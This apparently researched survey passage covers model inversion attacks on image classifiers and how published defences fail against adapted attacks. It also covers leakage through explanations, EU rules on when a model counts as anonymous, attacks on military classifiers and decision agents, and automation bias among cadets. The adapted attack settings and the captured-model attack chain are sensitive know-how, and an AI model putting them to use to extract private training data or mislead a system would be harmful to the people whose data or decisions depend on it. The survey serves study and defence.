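The most common training defence is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits how strongly each record can affect a training step and adds noise to the step. Differential privacy harmed simulated patients when it was applied to the warfarin formula. In Jin and colleagues' tests on faces, light noise cut the attack's success from 73% to 44% and left the classifier 97.3% accurate. Heavier noise cut the attack's success to 17%, but accuracy fell to 61.7%. The privacy parameter ε was above three million in all these settings, so the noise helped in practice but gave no meaningful privacy guarantee.

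Other defences target inversion directly. A face classifier needs to work out who is in a photograph, and can in principle discard everything else. MID, short for mutual information defence, penalises the model during training for outputs that reveal more about the photograph than necessary. BiDO (bilateral dependency optimisation) applies the same idea to the model's internal values Z, by minimising

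L(f(x), y) + λ₁ · d(X, Z) − λ₂ · d(Z, Y)

where d measures statistical dependence, X stands for the photographs and Y for the names. The second term discourages the internal values from depending on the photograph, and the third encourages them to depend on the name. A third defence, TL-DMI, trains only the later layers on private photographs.

Negative label smoothing changes the target confidences used to train the model. Ordinary training aims for a confidence of 1 in the right name and 0 in the others. With C names and a smoothing amount α, the targets become 1 − α + α/C for the right name and α/C for each of the others. A negative α makes the targets impossible to reach, because confidences must lie between 0 and 1. With four names and α = −0.2, for example, the targets are 1.15 and −0.05. Training keeps pushing the model towards them, which weakens the gradients that an inversion attack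 follows.

Trap-MID uses decoys. The owner plants a backdoor for each name, so that an attacker searching for an input with a high score finds the planted trigger instead of the person's face.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers usually test these defences with the Plug & Play attack at its published settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer asked whether the defences prevent reconstruction or only disrupt that particular search. They kept the attack's face generator but made the first steps of the search ten times larger, so that it could escape from pictures that no small change improves. They also replaced the attack's loss with the usual −log P in one version and a negatively smoothed loss in another.

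The smoothed loss uses the defence's own technique against it. As the model's confidence in the chosen name approaches 1, the slope of the usual loss shrinks to zero. With α = −0.05 and hundreds of names, the slope of the smoothed loss stays near −0.05, so the search always has a direction to follow.

Smith, Torp and Breuer tested 13 versions of a classifier: one without protection, nine with defences or experimental privacy training, and three with standard training techniques. The table shows some of their results on FaceScrub, with leakage measured by attack accuracy. For each model, the last column gives the best result among the standard attack and the two adapted ones.

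| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on new photographs | Leakage, standard attack | Leakage, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Some shortcut connections removed | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
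| Training on blended pictures (MixUp) | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |

Leakage rose in 12 of the 13 versions, by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. A real attacker could not pick the best attack for each model this way, but could use the attack with the smoothed loss every time, since it was the strongest against ten of the 12.

Distances computed with a separate face-recognition network also support the result, so it does not rest only on the second classifier used to compute attack accuracy. With negative label smoothing, the standard attack's reconstructions were an average distance of 1.22 from the nearest real photographs. The adapted attack reduced this to 0.80, about the same as the standard attack achieved on the undefended model.

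Most of the defences still helped against the adapted attacks. The model defended with TL-DMI leaked less than half as much as the undefended model. The increase in leakage also varied between data sets. On CelebA, leakage under negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Removing shortcut connections kept CelebA leakage at 7%, but the classifier's accuracy was only 54%, compared with 85% without a defence.

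### Why robust features help reconstruction

A classifier can recognise a person by robust features, such as the shape of the jaw, which survive small changes to the picture. It can also use faint patterns that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of these patterns are real regularities that also help a classifier on new photographs. They are called non-robust because an attacker can add or erase them with tiny changes. Many Type II adversarial examples work this way.

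The difference matters for inversion because the attacker follows the classifier's gradient. The gradient shows how to change the jaw if the classifier relies on it, but mostly points towards faint patterns if the classifier relies on those instead. A face generator may be unable to draw such patterns, and they would not make the face more recognisable anyway.

Researchers had seen signs of this in classifiers made robust by adversarial training. Adversarial training slightly alters each training picture in the way that most increases the current model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered picture correctly. The gradients of such classifiers tend to trace visible features, such as eyes and mouths. In 2019, Mejia and colleagues reported that adversarial training made models more vulnerable to inversion.

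*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, published by the same three researchers in July 2026, argues that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI make inversion harder by unintentionally pushing the classifier towards non-robust features.

The researchers first questioned whether these defences work by weakening the dependence on the training photographs. In the first layer they examined, BiDO's own measure of dependence was 73.7 with BiDO and 71.7 with no defence. When they changed the penalty's weight until the measure fell to 2.2, leakage was 81.5%, slightly higher than the 78.0% with the original setting.

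Next, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in each photograph before training. The attack still reached 59% on the resulting classifier, compared with 63% on a similarly accurate, undefended classifier trained on whole photographs. The generator can evidently fill in most of a face from the little the classifier has learned.

A third experiment is less convincing. The attack recovered no likenesses from a network that had memorised photographs with randomly shuffled names. But each name was then attached to photographs of many different people, so there was no typical face to find.

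To test their explanation, Torp and colleagues measured how often each classifier remained correct when an attacker could change every pixel by a small amount. Across 18 models, this measure and ordinary accuracy together explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. Some of that fit may be due to chance because there were so few models.

Among the defences, TL-DMI shows most clearly that protection can make a classifier easier to fool. When each pixel could change by about an eighth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, while that of the classifier defended with TL-DMI fell from 91% to zero. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker would have to feed such changes directly into the model as numbers. The defences made the classifiers easier to fool, but these figures do not show that they made a safe classifier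 unsafe. At the usual test limit of eight steps, practically every picture fooled every model, defended or not.

### Deliberately training on non-robust features

A correlation across 18 models cannot prove that non-robust features cause the privacy. Torp and colleagues therefore invented a training method that favours them, called anti-adversarial training (AT-AT). It minimises

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x + δ), y′)

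The first term is the ordinary error. In the second, y′ is a randomly chosen wrong name, and δ is a faint pattern that makes the current model output y′. If a pattern makes the model label Anna's photograph "Ben", training rewards the label "Ben" for the altered photograph. The model learns to rely more on the pattern and less on Anna's face.

The researchers trained ten classifiers and used the extra term in a random half of them. Average leakage was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. This is good evidence that the term caused the drop, at least for this kind of classifier and attack. The method was also the exception among the 13 versions in the October tests, with leakage on FaceScrub staying at 5.8% under the adapted attacks. The classifier was 94.1% accurate, almost the same as without protection.

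However, the method makes the classifier much easier to fool. In July the researchers presented it as a superior defence, but by October they described it as a tool for demonstrating the trade-off rather than a practical defence. It would be a poor choice for a passport gate, where some people have a strong motive to deceive the model.

The October study also tested whether robustness predicts leakage beyond the original three defences. The researchers fitted the relationship to the undefended model and those three, then used it to predict leakage in the others. The typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and evaluation, and 16 points with the adapted attacks and a different second classifier. Robustness is therefore a rough guide to how much a model leaks, but it is too imprecise to certify an individual model.

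### Do standard tests overstate or understate leakage?

The second classifier matters because it also relies on particular features. Smith, Torp and Breuer scored the reconstructions from the standard attack on FaceScrub with both the usual second classifier and an adversarially trained one.

| Version of the classifier | Leakage, usual second classifier | Leakage, robust second classifier |
|---|---|---|
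| No defence | 82% | 46% |
| BiDO | 75% | 49% |
| Negative label smoothing | 11% | 7% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 68% | 93% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43% | 90% |

Adversarial training appears to protect privacy when the usual second classifier scores the reconstructions, but measured leakage roughly doubles when a robust one does. The researchers do not treat either result as the truth. A robust second classifier may accept pictures from a robust target because both rely on the same features, even if a person would see no likeness. On the separate face-recognition network's measure, reconstructions were closer to the real photographs after weaker adversarial training than with the undefended model, but further away after stronger training.

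Smith, Torp and Breuer conclude that standard tests understate leakage, whereas Ho and colleagues conclude that they overstate it. Both can be right, because a weak attack misses leakage that a better one would find, while a lenient judge counts pictures that don't show the intended person. Suppose a standard test counts 10 successes in 100 attempts, but only 5 of the pictures show the intended person. A better attack then scores 70, of which 35 are real likenesses. The original count of 10 overstated how well the first attack worked, but still understated how much the model exposes. Smith, Torp and Breuer did not have people or a multimodal model judge the adapted attacks' pictures, so nobody knows how many of the additional successes are real likenesses.

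### Privacy from stable answers

Jin and colleagues use robustness to protect privacy, which seems to contradict the trade-off. Their service makes many copies of each submitted picture, adds random noise to each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and no other answer would get more than a share q. The service then returns the same answer for every picture within a distance

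R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If p is 84% and q is 16%, these numbers are about 1 and −1, so R is about σ. The service estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

Within that distance, the answer cannot help anyone tell pictures apart. This hampers the label-only attack, which makes small changes to a face to find where the predicted name changes. The table shows the results with 100 noisy copies per query.

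| Noise (σ) | Classifier's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

At σ = 0.10, the attack succeeded 4% of the time. Using more copies improved both accuracy and privacy but increased the computation needed for each query. The test pictures may have been easy, since the unprotected classifier got all 1,000 right.

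The method protected a single hidden attribute less well. Jin and colleagues tested it on a model that labels medical-insurance customers as high-risk and let the attacker search for ages up to 60 that fitted a positive label. At one noise setting, the typical range of possible ages widened from 23.5 to 27.7 years, while the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 93%.

These results are compatible with those of Torp and colleagues because the attackers have different access. Stable answers hide small differences from an attacker who sees only labels, while robust features help one who has the weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with the weights could also run the model without the added noise, so a company can use the method if it keeps the model on its own servers, but the method offers no protection once the weights are public.

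Even for a private model, the protection may be weaker than the table suggests. Jin and colleagues ran the attack at its recommended settings and did not adapt it to the noise, for example by making larger changes to the face. They also found that the method does not reliably stop an attacker from training a surrogate on the model's labels. The attacker could then invert the surrogate, as the LOKT attack does.

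### Explanations as a leak

Some services explain their scores, and an explanation can reveal much more than the score alone. A common method, Shapley values, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the facts used to compute the score. In the toy model that computes 2a + b, suppose the average answer to each question is 1.5, so the average score is 4.5. A score of 7 alone could come from (2,3) or (3,1). But if the explanation attributes +1 to a and +1.5 to b, then 2(a − 1.5) = 1 and b − 1.5 = 1.5, so the answers must be a = 2 and b = 3.

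Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, only four of which concern inversion or the inference of hidden attributes. One of the four proved that exact Shapley values from a linear regression reveal the whole input, as in the toy model. Another used explanations from commercial services to recover private features approximately. The attacker first submitted their own records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then used that relationship to infer someone else's features from a report about them.

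The attacker has to obtain the victim's report, which the victim may have shared or someone may have stolen. But the victim's record need not have been in the training data, so DP-SGD does not prevent the attack. Removing a sensitive attribute from the model's inputs may not help either. In one study, an attack inferred race or sex from explanations of models that did not use those attributes, because other facts were correlated with them.

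Explanations also make query limits less effective. In one experiment, an attacker who received gradients as explanations needed 10 queries to build a copy of a digit classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 using labels alone. Counterfactual advice to a loan applicant reveals a point just across the boundary between refusal and approval. With 1,000 queries to a service that gave such advice, another attacker built a surrogate that agreed with the target about 93% of the time.

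Switching explanations off does not remove the risk completely, since an attacker can train a surrogate and compute explanations from that. Adding noise to explanations has had mixed results. One simple method changed the accuracy of stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Another method, which combined clipping, masking and noise, reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average usefulness loss of at most 3.3%. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday recommend choosing a defence according to how an attacker would get the explanation. For stored reports, that means restricting who can read them and how long the service keeps them.

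### When does a model count as anonymous?

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a company has a strong reason to claim that its model contains no personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), sets out how national regulators should assess such claims. Ireland's regulator had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

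The board answered that it does not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Hamburg's commissioner had taken a different position on language models earlier that year. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference, or obtain it through queries, even by accident.

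Regulators have to consider every means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. But they also have to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure, so a company cannot rely only on hiding confidence scores. The EDPB lists differential privacy and resistance to attacks among the evidence a company can offer, but adds that no single item is conclusive.

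Low average leakage in a standard test would not be enough by itself. An adapted attack may recover far more, as it did with negative label smoothing. An average can also hide a few people whose faces the attacker recovers every time, and the board's test applies to each of them.

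## What has been shown about inverting military models?

Researchers have tested most inversion attacks and defences on celebrity faces or everyday pictures. The few published tests on military subjects use public pictures, simulations, or a Jeep as a stand-in for a target. A military classifier, by contrast, may be trained on secret photographs of enemy equipment, and even its list of classes could reveal what an army is looking for.

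### From a captured model to a misinformed commander

The feared attack begins when an enemy captures a model, perhaps inside a crashed drone, or sends it many queries. They invert the model to learn about its training data or purpose, and use what they learn to train a surrogate. They then use the surrogate to design inputs that mislead the original model, giving a commander who relies on that model a false picture of the battlefield.

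Two 2025 publications discuss how an attack on a military model could unfold, but neither describes a real incident. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues cover the early steps, warning that a captured model would expose its weights and that its training data could reveal an army's capabilities, weaknesses and plans. Shaza Arif covers the later steps in an article for The Forge, an Australian defence department website, and fears misdirected strikes and unintended escalation.

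The attack can easily fail because all five steps must succeed. If each step had an independent 50% chance, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. But an attacker can skip the inversion by searching for misleading inputs directly on a captured model, or by training a surrogate model on other photographs.

### A pipeline that scores leaks

Shumaker and colleagues built an automated pipeline to test image classifiers for leaks before an army deploys them. The US Military Academy at West Point sponsored the work. The pipeline inverts the target model several times for each class and scores the resulting pictures in four ways. Two of the scores use vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. "Loss" here means information lost to the attacker, so a higher loss is worse for the model's owner.

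| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Quality loss | Reconstructions that a second classifier, trained on separate data, assigns to the intended class |
| Feature loss | Reconstructions whose automatic caption points to the right class |
| Label loss | Cases in which a vision-language model picks the right class name for the reconstructions from a list |
| Model-stealing loss | The target model's training pictures that a surrogate classifies correctly after further training on the reconstructions |

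Quality loss is the usual attack accuracy, and model-stealing loss is the Knowledge Extraction Score. The combined score is

ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂ + ω₃r₃ + ω₄r₄

where each r is one of the four losses and the weights ω add up to 1. Shumaker and colleagues gave all four the same weight, so their score is a plain average. They rate a model as low risk below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65%, and high risk above 65%.

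### The ranking of three architectures

The researchers first compared three common architectures on STL-10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes. The attack adjusted generated pictures to raise the score for each class. The table shows the results with InstructBLIP, one of two captioning models they tried. The fourth column is calculated from the combined score and the other two losses.

| Architecture | Feature loss | Label loss | Average of quality and model-stealing loss | Combined score |
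|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.0% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 69.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 58.5% | 80.1% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.0% | 69.8% | 51.4% | 55.9% |

VGG16 was rated high risk and MobileNetV2 medium. ResNet50 was on the border between low and medium here, but low in the main comparison with the other captioning model. Making 50 or 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not noticeably raise the risk.

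The order depends on the two measures that use vision-language models. On quality loss alone, VGG16 leaked the least and MobileNetV2 the most. The result also depends on the attack. When the researchers inverted VGG16 with the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, the best of three settings took 48 hours and gave a combined score of 60.7%, only medium risk. That setting had higher quality and model-stealing losses than the quicker attack but a lower label loss.

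The scores may also be high because the attacker's generator was trained on ImageNet, the public collection from which the STL-10 pictures come. Its training data may have included some of the pictures that the attack was supposed to reveal. An army choosing an architecture would need to repeat the comparison on its own kind of data.

### Five classes of military vehicle

Shumaker and colleagues then tried the pipeline on a public collection of military vehicle pictures. They used only VGG16 and five classes: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air defence vehicles, and two families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicles, the BMP and the BTR. In a second run they tuned the image generator and the vision-language models on the vehicle pictures.

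| Measure | General priors | Priors tuned on the vehicle pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature loss | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Quality loss | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Model-stealing loss | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| Combined score | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both combined scores count as low risk. The 46% also comes from a test with an implausibly strong attacker, because the generator learned from the same pictures as the target model, and anyone who had those pictures would not need to reconstruct them. The researchers chose this set-up to estimate the highest risk.

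Guessing among five classes would be right 20% of the time. With general priors, label loss was about six percentage points above that and model-stealing loss about three. If quality loss is 100% and the other three measures are at 20%, the combined score is 40%, almost exactly what the researchers found. The fixed thresholds do not account for the score that guessing alone would produce. For a two-class model, guessing would give 50% on those three measures, so with a quality loss of 100% the combined score would be 62.5%. The pipeline would rate that model as medium risk even if the attacker had learned nothing.

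The near-perfect quality loss does not show that the pictures are good likenesses. The attack keeps pictures that the target model already assigns to the right class. In the first run, the second classifier assigned all of them to the same class as the target did, but it correctly classified only about 70% of real test photographs. Shumaker and colleagues conclude that the measure does not capture what the pictures show, and cite Ho and colleagues, who found the same problem with reconstructed faces.

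A low score does not show that military classifiers are safe either. The target model classified only about 70% of test pictures correctly, and the researchers think this is why it leaked less than the STL-10 models. A better classifier might leak more. CLIP, the vision-language model behind the label loss, was also a weak judge. It identified 11% of real test photographs before tuning and 36% afterwards. The tuned version identified 33% of reconstructions, which is close to its result on real photographs, so the low label loss may be due more to CLIP than to the target model.

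### Does inversion help to build a surrogate?

The vehicle test gives little reason to think so. As the researchers describe it, the surrogate starts as the second classifier, which classified about 70% of test pictures correctly. After further training on the reconstructions, the surrogate classified 25% correctly, or 29% with the tuned priors. An attacker would have done better to keep the second classifier unchanged. A different training method might avoid some of this damage, but the reconstructions evidently did not resemble real vehicles closely enough to help.

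Even perfect reconstructions of the training data might help an attacker little. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from around 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing that data. They trained a small classifier to label everyday pictures, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then altered test pictures to fool it, using surrogate models to simulate attackers who lacked the classifier's weights.

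| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker's knowledge of the training data reduced the classifier's accuracy by another five percentage points if the attacker also knew the architecture, and by another two if not. An attacker who knew neither still did great damage, because a surrogate model trained on similar pictures was good enough.

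However, the attacker's substitute pictures came from the same public collection as the real training data. An enemy may not have photographs of the same equipment taken with the same kind of sensor. Blurring the attacker's pictures to imitate such a difference weakened the attack by only two points, but a real difference could be much larger. Inversion would be most useful to an attacker who has no good substitute data, and neither study tested that case.

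Zhang and colleagues also considered how an army could prepare for the theft of a model. It could divide its training data among several models, deploy one and keep the rest in reserve. If an enemy stole the deployed model, the army would switch to another whose exact weights the enemy didn't know. But each model would have less data to learn from. When the data was split three ways, the models were 10–12% accurate under attack from someone who knew neither the data nor the architecture, compared with 18% for a single model. The researchers recommend splitting the data only when theft is likely.

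### Misleading inputs outside the laboratory

An input that fools a model as a computer file may fail as a physical object. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filming a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse three object detectors. They assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of each detector. When they inserted the patterns digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patterns sometimes stopped a detector from locating the Jeep correctly, but above about 100 feet the camera could not capture them clearly.

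Surveillance aircraft can fly much higher than that. The researchers estimate that an enemy might need patterns at least as large as football fields, which no vehicle could carry. They also calculate that even if a pattern worked on 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but consecutive frames look almost alike, so a pattern that works once may keep working.

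The results for other sensors were mixed. In simulated radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on such images raised it to 56%. In voice recordings, a sophisticated attack reduced a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while plain static reduced it to 56%. Zhang and colleagues warned that attacks on audio were improving quickly and could become practical.

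Combining sensors makes deception harder, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect radar. But several sensors can fail together. In 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds. The software discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. No attacker was involved, but a military system that combines its sensors badly could fail in the same way.

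Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. They did not study decoys, which make a model report something that isn't there. In the scenario they used, people review every detection but cannot watch all the footage. Many false detections could therefore overwhelm the reviewers, but the study does not establish how practical that would be.

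### Deceiving a simulated commander

Some researchers skip the earlier steps of an attack and assume that the attacker can already change a decision system's inputs. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, took this approach in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*. They built a strategy game, CyberStrike, in which an AI agent commands four hackers against a network of eight computers. Some computers defend others, and a hacker who attacks a defended computer is lost for the rest of the game. The agent must first find out which computers are defended, then work its way to the target.

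The agent receives 100 numbers describing the game. The researchers changed one of these numbers at one moment, without changing the game, then let play continue and compared the outcome with that of an undisturbed game. Of the ten changes that did the most damage on average, eight altered inputs describing which computers defended which. The worst hid a real link of this kind or added a false one, which could lead the agent to attack a defended computer too early.

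Timing also mattered. On average, changing that link around the tenth or fifteenth move did the most harm to the agent, while changing it in the first two moves slightly helped, so an attacker who acts too early may help the side they meant to deceive.

The researchers also tested whether attacks transferred among five agents trained with two standard methods, A2C and DQN. They designed each attack on one agent to make it take a particular action, then used the same attack on the others. A2C agents were about as vulnerable to attacks designed on other agents as to attacks designed on themselves, although they seldom took the action the attacker wanted. One DQN agent took the chosen action in 45.8% of attacks designed on it, and the other did so in 2.3% of attacks designed on it. Neither did so when the attack was designed on another agent. An attacker with a surrogate could therefore disrupt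 some agents but could not reliably make them take a chosen action.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, 2024) reports a similar weakness in a simulated battle. An attacker altered battlefield reports before they reached an AI agent directing one side's troops, and even small changes made the agent perform worse.

These two studies are good evidence that false inputs can spoil an AI agent's decisions, but they do not involve inversion. The agents also act without a human commander, who might notice that a report makes no sense or might accept it because of automation bias. The studies do not show how an enemy would get into the stream of reports. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy inside a military network could do more destructive things than subtly change a model's inputs.

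### Field tests by DARPA

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has set up a programme to find out how such attacks work in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. By that account, there was no confirmed case of an adversarial attack causing misdirection in operational use, whether or not the attack involved inversion. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

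SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and an autonomous drone. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also co-wrote the West Point pipeline study. His *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) lists eight weak points in a battlefield AI system. One is that an enemy could probe a model to extract information about it or recreate its training data.

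The programme's main measure does not count leaked data, however. It defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 6 km/h, P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, R is 2. If better tools reduce T to 0.2, R rises to 2.5, although the vehicle is no slower. Inversion raises R only if it makes an attack more disruptive, quicker or cheaper, so reconstructing secret photographs would not raise it by itself.

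SABER could still provide some of the missing evidence. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will have different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and the tests will examine how much this matters. This could show how much an enemy gains by capturing a model. The tests cover models that classify or detect things, not language models, so they will reveal little about planning tools that write advice for commanders.

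The work is still under way. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of an official contract notice, records a $3.9 million award to the arms company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. The programme is classified at the Secret level, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish anything, so some of the most relevant results may never become public.

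## When does a wrong or biased output become a wrong decision?

A wrong output from a decision-support system harms nobody until a person acts on it. An attacker may have caused the error, perhaps after inverting a captured model, or the tool's own search may have picked a plan that the model scores too highly. Errors can also come from outdated records or from a model that works worse in some places than in others. In each case, the harm depends on how many wrong outputs reach decision-makers and how often they notice the errors.

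### One detector in two districts

Suppose an army searches two districts with the same detector. Each district has 500 sites, 10 of which are real targets. The detector finds 90% of the real targets in both districts, but flags 5% of the other sites in district A and 15% in district B. This may be because ordinary houses in B look more like the military buildings in its training data.

| | District A | District B |
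|---|---|---|
| Real targets flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Other sites flagged | 24.5 | 73.5 |
| All alerts | 33.5 | 82.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 27% | 11% |

Most alerts are wrong even in district A, because real targets are rare. If r is the share of sites that are real targets, d the share of those that the detector finds, and f the share of other sites that it flags, the chance that an alert is right is

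r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

In district A, r is 0.02, d is 0.9 and f is 0.05, so 27% of the detector's alerts are right. If the district had 50 real targets instead of 10, the same detector's alerts would be right 67% of the time.

A single test can hide the difference between the districts. The detector is right about 900 of the 1,000 sites overall, so a supplier could truthfully report 90% accuracy. A commander who takes that figure as the chance that an alert is right will be badly wrong in both districts.

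Suppose one analyst in each district has eight hours to review the alerts, and approves all nine real targets. The analyst in A has about 14 minutes per alert and rejects 90% of the false ones, so two or three wrong sites go forward. The analyst in B has less than six minutes per alert. If the hurry means this analyst rejects only 70% of the false alerts, 22 wrong sites go forward. The army would then act on about nine times as many false alarms in B as in A, although the detector raised only three times as many.

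### How bias gets into the alerts

In 2025, Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examined why a military model might treat some groups worse than others. They describe two ways such bias can harm civilians.

A model may mistake harmless people or objects for threats. Its designers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter, although migrant workers also use them. A model that has learned to classify groups of armed men as targets might flag hunters, or guests at a celebration where people traditionally carry rifles. The risk is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the model must rely on assumptions about how enemies behave.

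A model may also fail to detect civilians. For example, a tool that checks for civilians near a target may miss people in wheelchairs if its training data include few of them. An analyst is less likely to catch this error than a false alarm, because there is nothing on the screen to question.

A wrong or biased output from an autonomous weapon causes harm directly, whereas one from a decision-support system does so only if someone acts on it. Bruun and Bo therefore want users to have several layers of verification. They also recommend training data that better represent the people and buildings where the army will use the system. They think the law of war may already require such steps, because it obliges armies to take constant care to spare civilians.

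To get better local data, however, an army has to collect more information about the local population. This can extend surveillance, and an enemy who captures the model may then have more to recover by inverting it. Bruun and Bo drew on interviews and a workshop, so they explain how bias could cause harm but do not measure how often it does.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

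After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

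| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Person changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Person did not change their answer to follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI (third row), the cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could help an attacker who corrupts a tool with a good test record.

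Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but their experiment cannot establish this. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. Since there were only two possible answers, many members of the public were close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

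The 45% in the last row of the table probably includes many rounds in which the first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine that is right. But only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% aversion would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations.

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A rule telling people to trust machines less would not have helped.

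The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. The cadets answered for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. Experienced officers in a real operation might be more careful, or more tired and hurried. Doctors might differ from both groups because they often know a patient's history and can order another test.

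### When users stop trusting the tool

An attack that makes an AI tool fail too obviously may lead people to stop using it, and the attack can then no longer affect their decisions. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue from earlier research that people quickly lose trust in an AI system after seeing a few conspicuous errors. Clinicians, for example, tend to reject a system's suggestions when these often conflict with what they know about the patient.

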